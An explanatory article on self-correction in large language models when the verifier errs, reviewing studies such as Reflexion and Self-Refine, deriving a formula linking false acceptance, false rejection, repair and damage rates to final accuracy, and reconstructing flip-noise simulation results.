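# Self-correction in language models when the verifier makes mistakes

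## What is self-correction, and what can the verifier get wrong?

In self-correction, a system built on a large language model answers a question, checks the answer, and then keeps or replaces it, without retraining the model. This is appealing because checking often looks easier than solving. For example, someone who cannot factor a large number can still multiply two candidate factors and see whether the product equals that number. Many researchers hoped that a language model could likewise find errors it had failed to avoid.

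The verifier is whatever checks the model's answers. It may be the same model under a different prompt, a second model, a program such as a test suite or, in experiments, the true answer. The verifier determines which answers get a second attempt, so a poor one can leave even a capable model with fewer correct answers than it started with.

### One question through the loop

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes several complete exchanges with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model has to find how much he spends in 30 days. The model first answered correctly that two yogurts cost half of $5, or $2.50, so he spends $75 in 30 days.

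The researchers then prompted the model, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model reported a mistake, although there was none. It again worked out that yogurt costs 2.50 dollars a day, but then multiplied by 15, the number of packs, instead of 30, the number of days. Finally, the researchers asked it to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, and the model changed 75 dollars to 37.50.

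The same prompts led GPT-3.5 to correct its answer to a different problem. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She has invited 16 friends, and bags cost 2 dollars each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 18 dollars. When it reviewed its answer, it removed the double discount and got the correct total of 24 dollars. It claimed to have found an error in much the same words in both this review and the earlier one, so the wording doesn't show which review was right.

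A verdict can also be hard to find in the text. On a problem about sheep, the review began with an apology for a mistake, reworked the sum, reached the same correct total and ended by reporting no problems. A setup like this one does not require an explicit "correct" or "incorrect", so the working verdict is whether the answer changes.

### Reflection and regeneration

Correction methods differ in whether the model sees its earlier answer when it tries again. In reflection, the earlier answer stays in the prompt; in regeneration, the system discards it and asks the question again. Terry's yogurt is an example of reflection, since the working that led to 75 dollars stayed in the prompt throughout. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, make the same distinction and call the two approaches "Rectify" and "Regenerate". Regeneration can still include guidance. In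 their method, the model answers a flagged question from scratch, with notes in the prompt about errors it made on similar training questions.

Two procedures that the test separates may still behave alike. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a chance to revise their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions. Over ten repeated runs, revising was not significantly better or worse than fresh sampling for four of the models, and it was slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the task was to guess the star rating behind a film review, all five models were significantly less accurate when they saw their first answer than when they simply answered again.

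Two methods from 2023 shaped most of the later work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has a single model write an answer, write feedback on it, and revise it, for up to four rounds. Each revision prompt contains all the earlier answers and feedback, so Self-Refine is a form of reflection. The model also supplies the verdict, because its feedback determines whether the loop stops.

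Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, split the work among an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that turns a failure into a written lesson for the next try. Who supplies the verdict depends on the experiment:

- On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the Evaluator compared the answer with the true one. That is an oracle verifier, which never errs and which no deployed system has.
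- On AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, it was either a language model or a hand-written rule that flagged an attempt for going in circles or taking more than 30 actions.
- On programming problems, it was a set of at most six unit tests that the model had written for itself.

The programming version of Reflexion is clearly reflection, since the prompt includes the previous code. The AlfWorld version is less clear, because the environment resets and the new attempt starts with up to three written lessons from earlier failures. Li and colleagues class all of Reflexion with the methods that reuse prior output. They also list its verifier as an oracle, but that label fits only the HotPotQA experiments, not the programming or AlfWorld ones.

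### The four cases of a verdict

An answer is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. The table shows the four combinations for an invented verifier and 200 first answers. Of these answers, 160 are correct, so the initial accuracy (p) is 80%.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 144 | 16 (false rejections) | 160 |
| First answer wrong | 12 (false acceptances) | 28 | 40 |
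| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The false acceptance rate (a) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes, here 12 of 40, or 30%. The false rejection rate (r) is the share of correct answers that it flags as wrong, here 16 of 160, or 10%.

These errors have different consequences. A false acceptance leaves a wrong answer in place, so the system misses a possible repair but does no worse than if it had never checked. A false rejection sends a correct answer back for another attempt, which at best leaves it correct. Even the 28 justified rejections only give the system a chance to repair the answer, since the second attempt may be wrong too.

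Published error rates depend on the denominator used. This verifier rejects only 10% of correct answers, but 16 of the 44 answers it rejects, more than a third, were already correct. This proportion grows with the model's initial accuracy, which is why the same verifier can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. The next section gives the exact relationship in a formula for accuracy.

Self-Refine gives an example of a high false acceptance rate. On mathematics problems, the method left GPT-3.5's accuracy unchanged at 64.1% and raised ChatGPT's and GPT-4's by 0.2 points each. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. ChatGPT's first answers were right 74.8% of the time, so if the 94% refers to those first answers, the model accepted at least three quarters of its wrong ones. Gains rose above 5% when an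 outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

Reflexion's programming experiments produced both errors. Shinn and colleagues considered false rejection less harmful because the model may recognise that a test is faulty and leave its code alone, whereas a false acceptance ends the loop with a wrong program. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 scored 80.1% without Reflexion and 77.1% with it. Shinn and colleagues attributed this drop to false acceptances. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on the similar HumanEval set, where Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%.

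Wrongly accepted programs explain why accuracy did not rise, but they cannot explain why it fell by three points, because the loop never changes them. The loss must come from revisions that broke correct programs the tests had rejected, or from chance differences between the runs. Revisions could have caused the loss, since 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests were correct. None of these percentages is a or r, because they are shares of the accepted or rejected programs. Assuming that they describe first attempts at 80% accuracy, they convert to a false acceptance rate of roughly two thirds and a false rejection rate of about 12%.

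A further experiment removed the verifier. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided, 68% with full Reflexion, and 52% with Reflexion but no tests. Without the tests it had no way to stop early, so it revised every program, in effect a false rejection rate of 100%.

The rates a and r describe only verdicts, which compare a label with the truth. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) treats the effects of revision separately, as repair and damage, which compare the answer before revision with the answer after it.

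### How the verifier became the central issue

Early self-correction methods with large reported gains on reasoning tasks used the true answers to decide when to stop revising. Reflexion did this on HotPotQA, as did RCI, a method Geunwoo Kim and colleagues published in the same year. Huang and colleagues reran this kind of correction with the true answers, for up to two rounds, and then without them, so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

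| Model and benchmark | First answer | Self-judged, round 1 | Self-judged, round 2 | True labels decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4 got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of judging its own answers, and 195 when labels were used to decide which answers to revise. Reitich inferred from these totals that the model repaired exactly four of its nine errors with labels, since no correct answer could become wrong. In the self-judged round, it damaged between 8 and 17 correct answers and repaired between zero and nine wrong ones. By a sign test, eight damaged and none repaired would be hard to attribute to chance (p about 0.008), but 17 damaged and nine repaired would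 not (p about 0.17). The broader finding rests on the same pattern appearing in other models. GPT-4-Turbo also lost accuracy, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds.

Part of the damage came from the prompt, because asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. With a neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, but none of the wordings the researchers tried produced a gain there. They concluded that the models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning", and that the key to making self-correction work was to prevent changes to correct answers.

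The label-guided column also overstates the model's ability to correct its answers. CommonSenseQA offers five options, and each time the oracle marks an answer wrong, it eliminates one. Guessing at random among the remaining options for two rounds would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%. The table reports 89.7%, so most of the gain could have come from the oracle's verdicts alone.

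Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in their 2024 survey of the wider literature, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no major study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers improved those answers on general tasks under fair conditions. Many positive results depended on true labels, as Reflexion's did, or on weak prompts for the first answer, which they found in Self-Refine. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, and after fine-tuning on large datasets. It also worked on some tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can verify one at a time. They concluded that the bottleneck is producing reliable feedback, since models could generally repair an answer once they had it.

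Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 correction methods on a new benchmark, CorrectBench. Averaged over the prompting and tool-based methods, accuracy rose by 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by 5.0 on the MATH benchmark, but fell by 1.4 on GSM8K. Models already trained to reason at length gained little. Each dataset had only about 100 questions, and the GPQA baseline of 18.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the GPQA gain may have little to do with reasoning.

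Other before-and-after comparisons raise similar doubts. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in content from changes in whether the scoring program can read the answer, and finds that in small and mid-sized models nearly all of the change in accuracy comes from formatting. Zhang (2026) reports in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K when it revised every answer. CorrectBench reports 81.6% on GSM8K for the same model without revision, so the 17.4% probably reflects a problem with the output format or the setup more than with arithmetic. Across the 29 open-weight models in Zhang's study, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

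Ease of checking still seems to matter a great deal. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Checking a proposed set of values is mechanical, even though finding one is hard. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on SAT from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any correct answers wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model corrected 12.75% of all answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by half a point.

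## How does a verifier's error rate change the final accuracy?

In the invented example from earlier, the verifier checked 200 answers and rejected 16 of the 160 correct ones and 28 of the 40 wrong ones. If a second attempt at the rejected answers ruins half of the correct ones and repairs 40% of the wrong ones, the system loses 8 correct answers and gains about 11, so it finishes with roughly 163 correct answers instead of 160. If the second attempt ruined only a tenth of the correct ones, the system would finish with roughly 170. The final accuracy depends on the verifier's two error rates, on how often the second attempt ruins correct answers and repairs wrong ones, and on how many answers were correct to begin with.

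### The formula for one round

Correct and wrong answers never mix during the round, so each group has its own account. A share p of the answers is correct. The verifier rejects a share r of these, and the second attempt ruins a share d of the rejected ones, which costs p·r·d. The remaining share, 1 − p, is wrong. The verifier catches 1 − a of these, and the second attempt repairs a share c of the caught ones, which gains (1 − p)(1 − a)·c. The accuracy after one round, A, is therefore

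A = p − p·r·d + (1 − p)(1 − a)·c

For the invented verifier, with d = 0.5 and c = 0.4, this is 0.8 − 0.04 + 0.056 = 0.816.

When all the rates come from the same set of answers, the formula holds exactly because it only tallies the answers gained and lost. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives full counts for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, on 1,319 GSM8K questions. The model first got 367 right and 952 wrong. A detector that looked for signs of error in the written working flagged 67 of the right answers and 473 of the wrong ones. Retries made 50 of the 67 wrong and corrected 58 of the 473, a net gain of eight correct answers, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

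Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derive the same relation in terms of error rates. Their verifier looks up a model's chemical claims in databases and, when a claim fails, gives the model the correct value. Across four models, 22% of molecular formulas were wrong at first. The verifier caught 82% of these and the models repaired 97% of those caught, which should leave 4.5% wrong. The researchers observed 4%. This is a weak test because the rates came from the same runs and the calculation omits the damage term.

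### What the formula assumes

Most people who use the formula want to predict how a better or worse verifier would change the final accuracy. They change a and r while holding c and d fixed, which assumes that the repair and damage rates do not depend on which answers the verifier misjudges.

The damage and repair rates can depend on which answers the verifier rejects. The correct answers it rejects might be mostly ones the model reached by shaky reasoning, and the model may be especially likely to get those wrong on a second attempt. The damage rate among them would then be higher than among correct answers in general. A verifier that catches only careless slips will make the repair rate look high, but if a stricter verifier also catches misunderstandings, the model may be able to repair few of the extra answers flagged.

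Hegde estimates that a perfect detector would gain about 66 questions instead of eight, assuming the same 540 retries and the same 12.3% repair rate. But the 12.3% comes from failures that the existing detector could find, and a better detector would flag other kinds. Hegde calls the fixed rate "a real assumption" and treats the 66 as a first-order estimate.

The assumption is safest in simulations that randomly reverse some of an oracle's verdicts. The falsely rejected answers are then a random sample of the correct ones, so on average they are no more likely than the rest to become wrong when the model revises them.

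### When both errors are equally common

Random reversal also simplifies the formula. If each verdict flips with probability ε, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both ε. Substituting a = r = ε and collecting terms gives

A = p + (1 − p)c − ε·[(1 − p)c + p·d]

This is a straight line. It starts at p + (1 − p)c, the accuracy with an oracle verifier, and has slope −[(1 − p)c + p·d]. At ε = 1 every verdict is backwards, so the system revises all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, and accuracy is p(1 − d). The line crosses the initial accuracy at

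ε* = (1 − p)c / [(1 − p)c + p·d]

Below ε* the correction round helps, and above it the model would have done better to keep its first answers.

The table compares two methods for a model that starts at 80% accuracy. Both fix 40% of the wrong answers they receive, but one changes half of the correct answers to wrong ones and the other changes a tenth.

| Flip noise ε | Accuracy with d = 0.5 | Accuracy with d = 0.1 |
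|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.864 |
| 0.167 | 0.800 (break-even) | 0.853 |
| 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.800 (break-even) |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.720 |

With a perfect verifier, the methods tie at 0.88 because neither revises a correct answer. An experiment with an oracle therefore can't reveal even a large difference in damage rates. At 30% noise, the gap is almost ten points, and the method with the higher damage rate falls more than six points below its starting accuracy.

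The gentler method breaks even at ε = 0.5 because revising every answer would leave accuracy unchanged. It would repair 40% of the wrong fifth and ruin 10% of the correct four fifths, and each comes to 8% of all answers. At ε = 0.5 the verdict is random, with a discrimination (J) of zero, so the system revises a random half of the answers, which also changes nothing on average. In general, ε* is above 0.5 only if revising every answer would raise accuracy. Such a method improves accuracy even without a verifier, although a good verifier would increase the gain.

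### The two errors have different prices

Real verifiers rarely make false rejections and false acceptances equally often, and the two errors seldom reduce accuracy equally. Each percentage point of false rejection lowers final accuracy by p·d points, and each point of false acceptance lowers it by (1 − p)·c points. In the example with d = 0.5, these reductions are 0.40 and 0.08 points, so a point of false rejection lowers accuracy five times as much.

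A verifier that passes 20% of wrong answers but never rejects a correct one brings accuracy to 0.864, close to the oracle's 0.88. A verifier that catches every wrong answer but also rejects 20% of correct ones leaves accuracy at its starting value of 0.80. Passing half of the wrong answers does as much harm as rejecting a tenth of the correct ones, since either error alone brings accuracy to 0.84.

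The ratio between the two errors' effects depends on the method and the model. With a damage rate of d = 0.1, both errors lower final accuracy by 0.08 per unit of error rate. At lower damage rates, false rejection does less harm than false acceptance, as Shinn and colleagues expected in programming. For a model that starts at 30% accuracy, with c = 0.4 and d = 0.5, false acceptance lowers final accuracy by 0.28 per unit, against 0.15 for false rejection. With the same c and d but a starting accuracy of 95%, false rejection lowers final accuracy about 24 times as much as false acceptance.

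Self-correction cannot improve the accuracy of a model that makes no errors. Polat and colleagues asked four models for 35 physical constants, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all of them right. After correction, their accuracies fell to 97.1% and 94.3%, equivalent to losing one and two constants. These drops are too small to be statistically significant, but every one followed a false rejection. The verifier's reference data was partly at fault because it used an outdated convention for one constant, and the losses disappeared once the researchers corrected the data.

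### Why strong models have less to gain

Reitich's version of the formula has no separate terms for the verifier. It gives the change in accuracy as (1 − p) times the share of all wrong answers that became correct (the overall repair rate), minus p times the share of all correct answers that became wrong (the overall damage rate). Both rates already include the effect of the verifier's verdicts. In the notation of the one-round formula, the overall repair rate is (1 − a)·c and the overall damage rate is r·d.

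Repair and damage rates depend on whether they are measured over all drafts or only over those sent to repair. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a system that repairs answers to financial questions, using two Qwen3 models and a Mistral model. Each draft was scored on the separate facts that a complete answer must contain. Among the drafts sent to repair, the system recovered 20.3% of the missing facts and damaged 5.3% of the correct ones. Over all drafts, it recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%. Dividing the overall rates by the rates for repaired drafts suggests that the drafts sent to repair accounted for about 72% of the missing facts and 40% of the correct ones, though this is approximate because the percentages are averages over nine combinations of model and dataset.

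A round helps only if the overall repair rate is more than p/(1 − p) times the overall damage rate. This factor is the number of correct first answers for each wrong one. Reitich points out that it rises steeply with initial accuracy. It is 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round that damages more than one in 19 correct answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 started at 95.5%, where the factor is about 21.

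Guo and colleagues use the same condition to decide which drafts to repair. They solve it for the share of missing facts above which a repair recovers more facts than it damages. A generic request to check and revise recovered 8.1% of missing facts and damaged 6.7% of correct ones, so it produces a net gain only if at least 45% of the facts are missing or wrong at the start. For their own system, the threshold is about 13%.

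Reitich's paired counts show how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. The open-weight models Llama 3.2 and Mistral each answered the same 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt. No verifier chose which problems to repeat.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution |
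|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 0.838 | 0.346 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
| Correct answers damaged | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Accuracy after | 0.674 | 0.852 |

Llama 3.2 had only 81 wrong answers, so even repairing all of them could not have made up for the 114 right answers it damaged. Mistral started with far more room to improve, but it also had better help, so both rates differ between the columns and starting accuracy explains only part of the difference in results. Applying Llama 3.2's repair rate of 39.5% and damage rate of 27.2% to a model that started at 34.6% isolates the effect of starting accuracy. That model's accuracy would rise sixteen points, to about 51%, whereas Llama 3.2's fell sixteen points at the same rates.

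That calculation is hypothetical, and Reitich also found that the rates do not always carry over to other sets of problems. When Mistral received Llama 3.2's solutions, rates estimated from some problems predicted overall accuracy on new ones to within 0.8 points on average, as long as the mix of simple and deeply nested problems stayed the same. For sets with only one depth of nesting, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8 points. A verifier that errs more on hard problems would similarly change the mix of answers sent for revision, so the assumption of fixed rates may not hold outside random-flip simulations.

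The pattern also appears when models reconsider their own answers. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models of that period each question twice. They had already derived an equivalent identity, which uses the share of correct answers that stay correct instead of the damage rate. The table shows percentages for four of these models on GSM8K, along with the repair rate each would have needed to break even.

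| Model | First accuracy | Overall damage rate | Repair rate needed | Repair rate measured | Second accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 8.3 | 20 | 44.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 4.4 | 19 | 33.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 3.2 | 47 | 23.9 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 0.1 | 2 | 7.5 | 95.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo damaged a smaller share of its correct answers than Llama3-8B did, but still lost accuracy. It would have lost a little even with Llama3-8B's much higher repair rate. Qwen2.5-72B repaired fewer than one in thirteen of its wrong answers, but its accuracy rose slightly because it hardly ever changed a correct one. Zhang considers this base-rate effect especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

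A higher repair rate doesn't help if the damage rate rises too much with it. Yang and colleagues compared asking Llama3-8B again on GSM8K with giving it a prompt that encouraged criticism. The prompt raised the repair rate from 44.9% to 47.9%, but it also raised the damage rate from 8.3% to 22.3%. By their identity, the second answers would be about 69% accurate, two points below the first answers, whereas asking again had gained seven points.

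Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently reached the same threshold as Reitich. They recommend revising only when the repair rate divided by the damage rate exceeds p/(1 − p). They tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6. It did not change o4-mini's accuracy, and it lowered accuracy for other models, including GPT-5. The models that avoided a loss all damaged fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers.

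The 0.5% figure is better read as a limit for strong models than as a general one. With a damage rate of 0.5%, a model that starts at 95% accuracy needs a repair rate of 9.5% to break even, while one that starts at 71% needs only 1.2%. In the earlier experiment, Llama3-8B gained seven points even though its damage rate was more than 16 times as high.

Liu and Meng also deliberately changed the damage rate, using a prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer before revising. The rate fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. A 2% damage rate can lower accuracy by at most two points in a single round, so most of the original loss presumably built up over repeated rounds.

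Small changes can also build up across the steps of a longer task. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) applies the one-round condition to each step of an agent's work, so checking a step helps only if (1 − p)(1 − a)·c is greater than p·r·d. If ten steps each succeed independently 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. Adding a verifier with 10% noise and a repair rate of 0.4 at every step lowers that to about 44% if the damage rate is 0.5, but raises it to about 65% if the damage rate is 0.1. The paper presents this compounding as a hypothesis because its data from a business agent do not yet test it cleanly.

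## What do the flip-noise simulations show?

The one-round formula implies that accuracy falls linearly as noise reverses more of an oracle's verdicts, and falls faster for methods that damage more correct answers. Li and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. As noise rose, accuracy fell gradually with their own regeneration method and sharply with two methods that reuse the earlier answer. This is the most direct evidence that regeneration tolerates a poor verifier better than reflection does, although the methods also differed in ways other than whether they kept the old answer.

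### The procedure

The simulation works as follows:

1. The model answers a test question.
2. A program compares the answer with the true one and produces an oracle verdict, correct or incorrect.
3. The program reverses the verdict with probability ε, independently of every other verdict.
4. If the resulting verdict is "correct", the answer stands. Otherwise the correction method replaces it.
5. The researchers score the final answers against the true ones and repeat the run at other noise rates between 0 and 1.

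For comparison, a flat line shows the few-shot baseline, which is the accuracy of a model that answers once after seeing a few worked examples.

The first of the three methods is Reflexion, with its written lessons after each rejection and a set number of iterations.

The second method comes from Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), who wanted to teach small models to reflect by training them on their own output. In *ReflectEvo*, they had a model answer questions from 17 datasets and compared each answer with a reference. When the answer was wrong, the same model wrote a reflection and then a second answer. This produced about 460,000 reflection samples. The version used here fine-tunes the model only on reflections that led to a correct second answer. At test time, the original model answers first. If the verdict is "incorrect", the fine-tuned model reflects and revises the answer once.

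The first answer was wrong in all of those training examples, so the fine-tuned model was never trained on a case where the best response to a rejection was to keep the answer. This may be one reason why false rejections hurt its performance.

RM-Regen, the third method, depends on a "reflection memory" the researchers build in advance. The base model attempts each training question several times. If every attempt fails, a stronger teacher model, GPT-5-mini, explains the mistake, writes a corrected solution and states a general principle in under 20 words. It also shortens the wrong solution so the error stands out. The researchers drop cases where the teacher's correction is wrong, and they add questions the base model solved.

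At test time, the model first answers without the memory. If the verdict is "incorrect", the system discards the answer, retrieves the stored examples most similar to the question, and has the model answer again with those examples in the prompt. It retries only once. In normal use, the model judges its own answers with the help of the memory, but in the noise experiment the verdict comes from the flipped oracle.

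### The results with no noise

The researchers used nine benchmarks covering mathematics, common-sense questions, symbol puzzles, law and news headlines. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy (%) when the verifier makes no mistakes.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Few-shot baseline, no correction | 64.19 |
| ReflectEvo | 64.74 |
| Reflexion, three iterations | 73.26 |
| Reflexion, five iterations | 75.48 |
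| RM-Regen, one regeneration | 75.85 |

These averages weight each benchmark by its number of questions, about 2,700 in total. The lead of RM-Regen over five iterations of Reflexion therefore comes to about ten questions. (The baseline's scores on the nine benchmarks average 63.6 on the same weighting, slightly below the published 64.19, but the difference is too small to affect anything below.)

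All three methods perform worse as the noise rises. Reflexion and ReflectEvo drop sharply, while RM-Regen declines much more slowly and performs best at every noise rate.

The comparison probably understates how well ReflectEvo can perform. Li and colleagues chose a version that trains reflection and correction in two separate stages, because it had done best on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. In the original experiments, a second attempt with this version raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on LogiQA from 30.2% to 49.4%. On the MATH benchmark, it raised accuracy only from 14.4% to 14.5%, while a one-stage version reached 23.6%. For the six benchmarks outside mathematics, Li and colleagues used a model trained on LogiQA data, so ReflectEvo was also tested on unfamiliar kinds of question.

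ReflectEvo's starting point is unclear too. On the headline benchmark it scored 62% with an oracle verifier, below the few-shot baseline of 67%. An oracle never sends a correct answer for revision, so correction can't have lowered the score. ReflectEvo's first answers must have been less accurate than the baseline's, and part of the gap between its curve and the others may be unrelated to noise.

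### How steep is the RM-Regen line?

Li and colleagues plot the noisy results as curves but don't give damage rates. Some of their other results make it possible to estimate the RM-Regen curve. They also tested RM-Primed, a variant that has no verifier and includes the retrieved examples in the first prompt. By their description, RM-Regen gives the model the same question and retrieved examples when it regenerates a rejected answer. If the model also responds in the same way, the RM-Primed results show what would happen if RM-Regen regenerated every answer.

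On Llama, keeping every first answer scores 64.19%, regenerating only the wrong ones scores 75.85%, and regenerating all of them scores 68.23%. The last two differ only in whether the correct answers are also regenerated, so doing that must lower the score by 7.62 points. Dividing this by the 64.19% of first answers that were correct gives a damage rate of about 12%. Regenerating the wrong answers raises the score by 11.66 points, and dividing that by the 35.81% that were wrong gives a repair rate of about 33%.

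At ε = 1 the system would regenerate only the correct answers, so its accuracy would be 64.19 − 7.62, or about 56.6%. The same calculation gives a very different line for GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The baseline there is 41.25%, the oracle score is 68.6% and the RM-Primed score is 44.6%, which implies a damage rate of about 58%. The accuracies below, in percent, are reconstructed rather than read from the published curves.

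| Flip noise ε | Llama-3.1-8B, nine benchmarks | GPT-3.5, GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 75.9 | 68.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| 0.4 | 68.1 | 48.1 |
| 0.6 | 64.3 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 56.6 | 17.3 |
| Break-even ε | about 0.60 | about 0.53 |

The Llama column matches the published description of a gentle decline. Ten percentage points of noise lower accuracy by about two points. The method stays above the baseline until the verdicts are worse than a coin toss, because the memory helps on average even when the system applies it to every question. The curve is therefore flat partly because the prompt is good, and regeneration without a good prompt would not necessarily give a similarly flat one.

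The GPT-3.5 column is more doubtful. A damage rate of 58% means the model, given the memory, would solve only 42% of the questions it had already answered correctly. Yet it repairs 46.55% of the questions it had answered wrongly, which should be harder. More likely, RM-Primed and the regeneration step behave differently on this benchmark, in which case the true line is less steep than it appears in the table.

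The slope also varies across benchmarks for Llama, which an average over nine benchmarks does not show. By the same method, moving from ε = 0 to ε = 1 would lower accuracy by about 10 points on news headlines and 29 on a puzzle about the last letters of words. On MATH, putting the memory in every prompt lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 70.0%, so the estimated break-even is about 0.46. For LegalBench, a set of legal questions, it is about 0.9, though the researchers tested only 95 of the questions.

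### Checks on the repair rates

Li and colleagues report repair rates directly for GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard. With an oracle verifier, RM-Regen repaired 46.55% of the wrong answers, and Reflexion repaired 10.47% with five iterations. An oracle causes no damage, so the final accuracy depends only on the repair rate and the baseline accuracy of 41.25%. The formula gives 41.25 + 58.75 × 0.4655 = 68.6% for RM-Regen and 47.4% for Reflexion, which match the reported accuracies.

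The researchers probably calculated the repair rates from the accuracies, using a baseline measured on a smaller set, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not an independent test. The test set had 500 questions, and 41.25% of 500 is not a whole number, although 41.25% of 400 is 165. No whole number of repaired answers out of roughly 294 wrong ones rounds to 46.55% either.

The results with the model's own verdicts appear to come from actual counts. In that setting, RM-Regen repaired 38.63% of the wrong answers and damaged 4.48% of the correct ones. For 500 answers, the only counts that fit both percentages are 107 repaired of 277 wrong and 10 damaged of 223 correct. Together they give 320 correct answers, or 64.0%, the published score.

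These counts imply that the first answers were 44.6% accurate. That matches the RM-Primed score rather than the few-shot baseline, so the first answers in this run may already have used the memory. If so, regeneration corrected 107 answers that RM-Primed had got wrong, which is another reason to doubt that the two are interchangeable on GSM-Hard.

On Llama, RM-Regen reached 68.05% using the model's own verdicts, about five fewer correct answers than RM-Primed got without a verifier. The reconstructed line reaches that accuracy at a flip noise of about 0.4, so self-verification gave about the same final score as an oracle with two in five verdicts reversed. The comparison applies only to the final score, because real verdicts do not err at random. GPT-3.5 gained more from checking its answers, reaching 69.87% compared with 66.01% for RM-Primed.

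When Llama had to judge its own answers, three revision methods scored below the 64.19% it achieved without correction. Over three iterations, Self-Refine scored 52.64%, and ProCo, which checks an answer by solving a related question, scored 57.41%. ST CoT, which asks the model to think further when its answers are uncertain, scored 63.68%. These results support the general pattern in the noise experiment, but each method used its own verifier, so the gaps do not measure the effect of revision alone.

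### Did each iteration get a new flip?

For RM-Regen, each question has a single verdict and at most one new answer, so step 3 is unambiguous, but Reflexion checks the answer again after every revision. Li and colleagues say they flipped each oracle label independently. They don't say whether they drew a new flip at each iteration or kept one for the whole question, or how many iterations the plotted curve uses.

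If the flip stays the same throughout the loop, the verifier is wrong on every check of a flipped question. It rejects every correct answer and accepts the first wrong one, so the loop runs until the model produces a wrong answer or runs out of iterations. With a new flip at each check, a correct answer that survives one false rejection will probably pass the next check, and the verifier may catch a newly damaged answer in time for another repair. But new flips also give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer or reject a repaired one.

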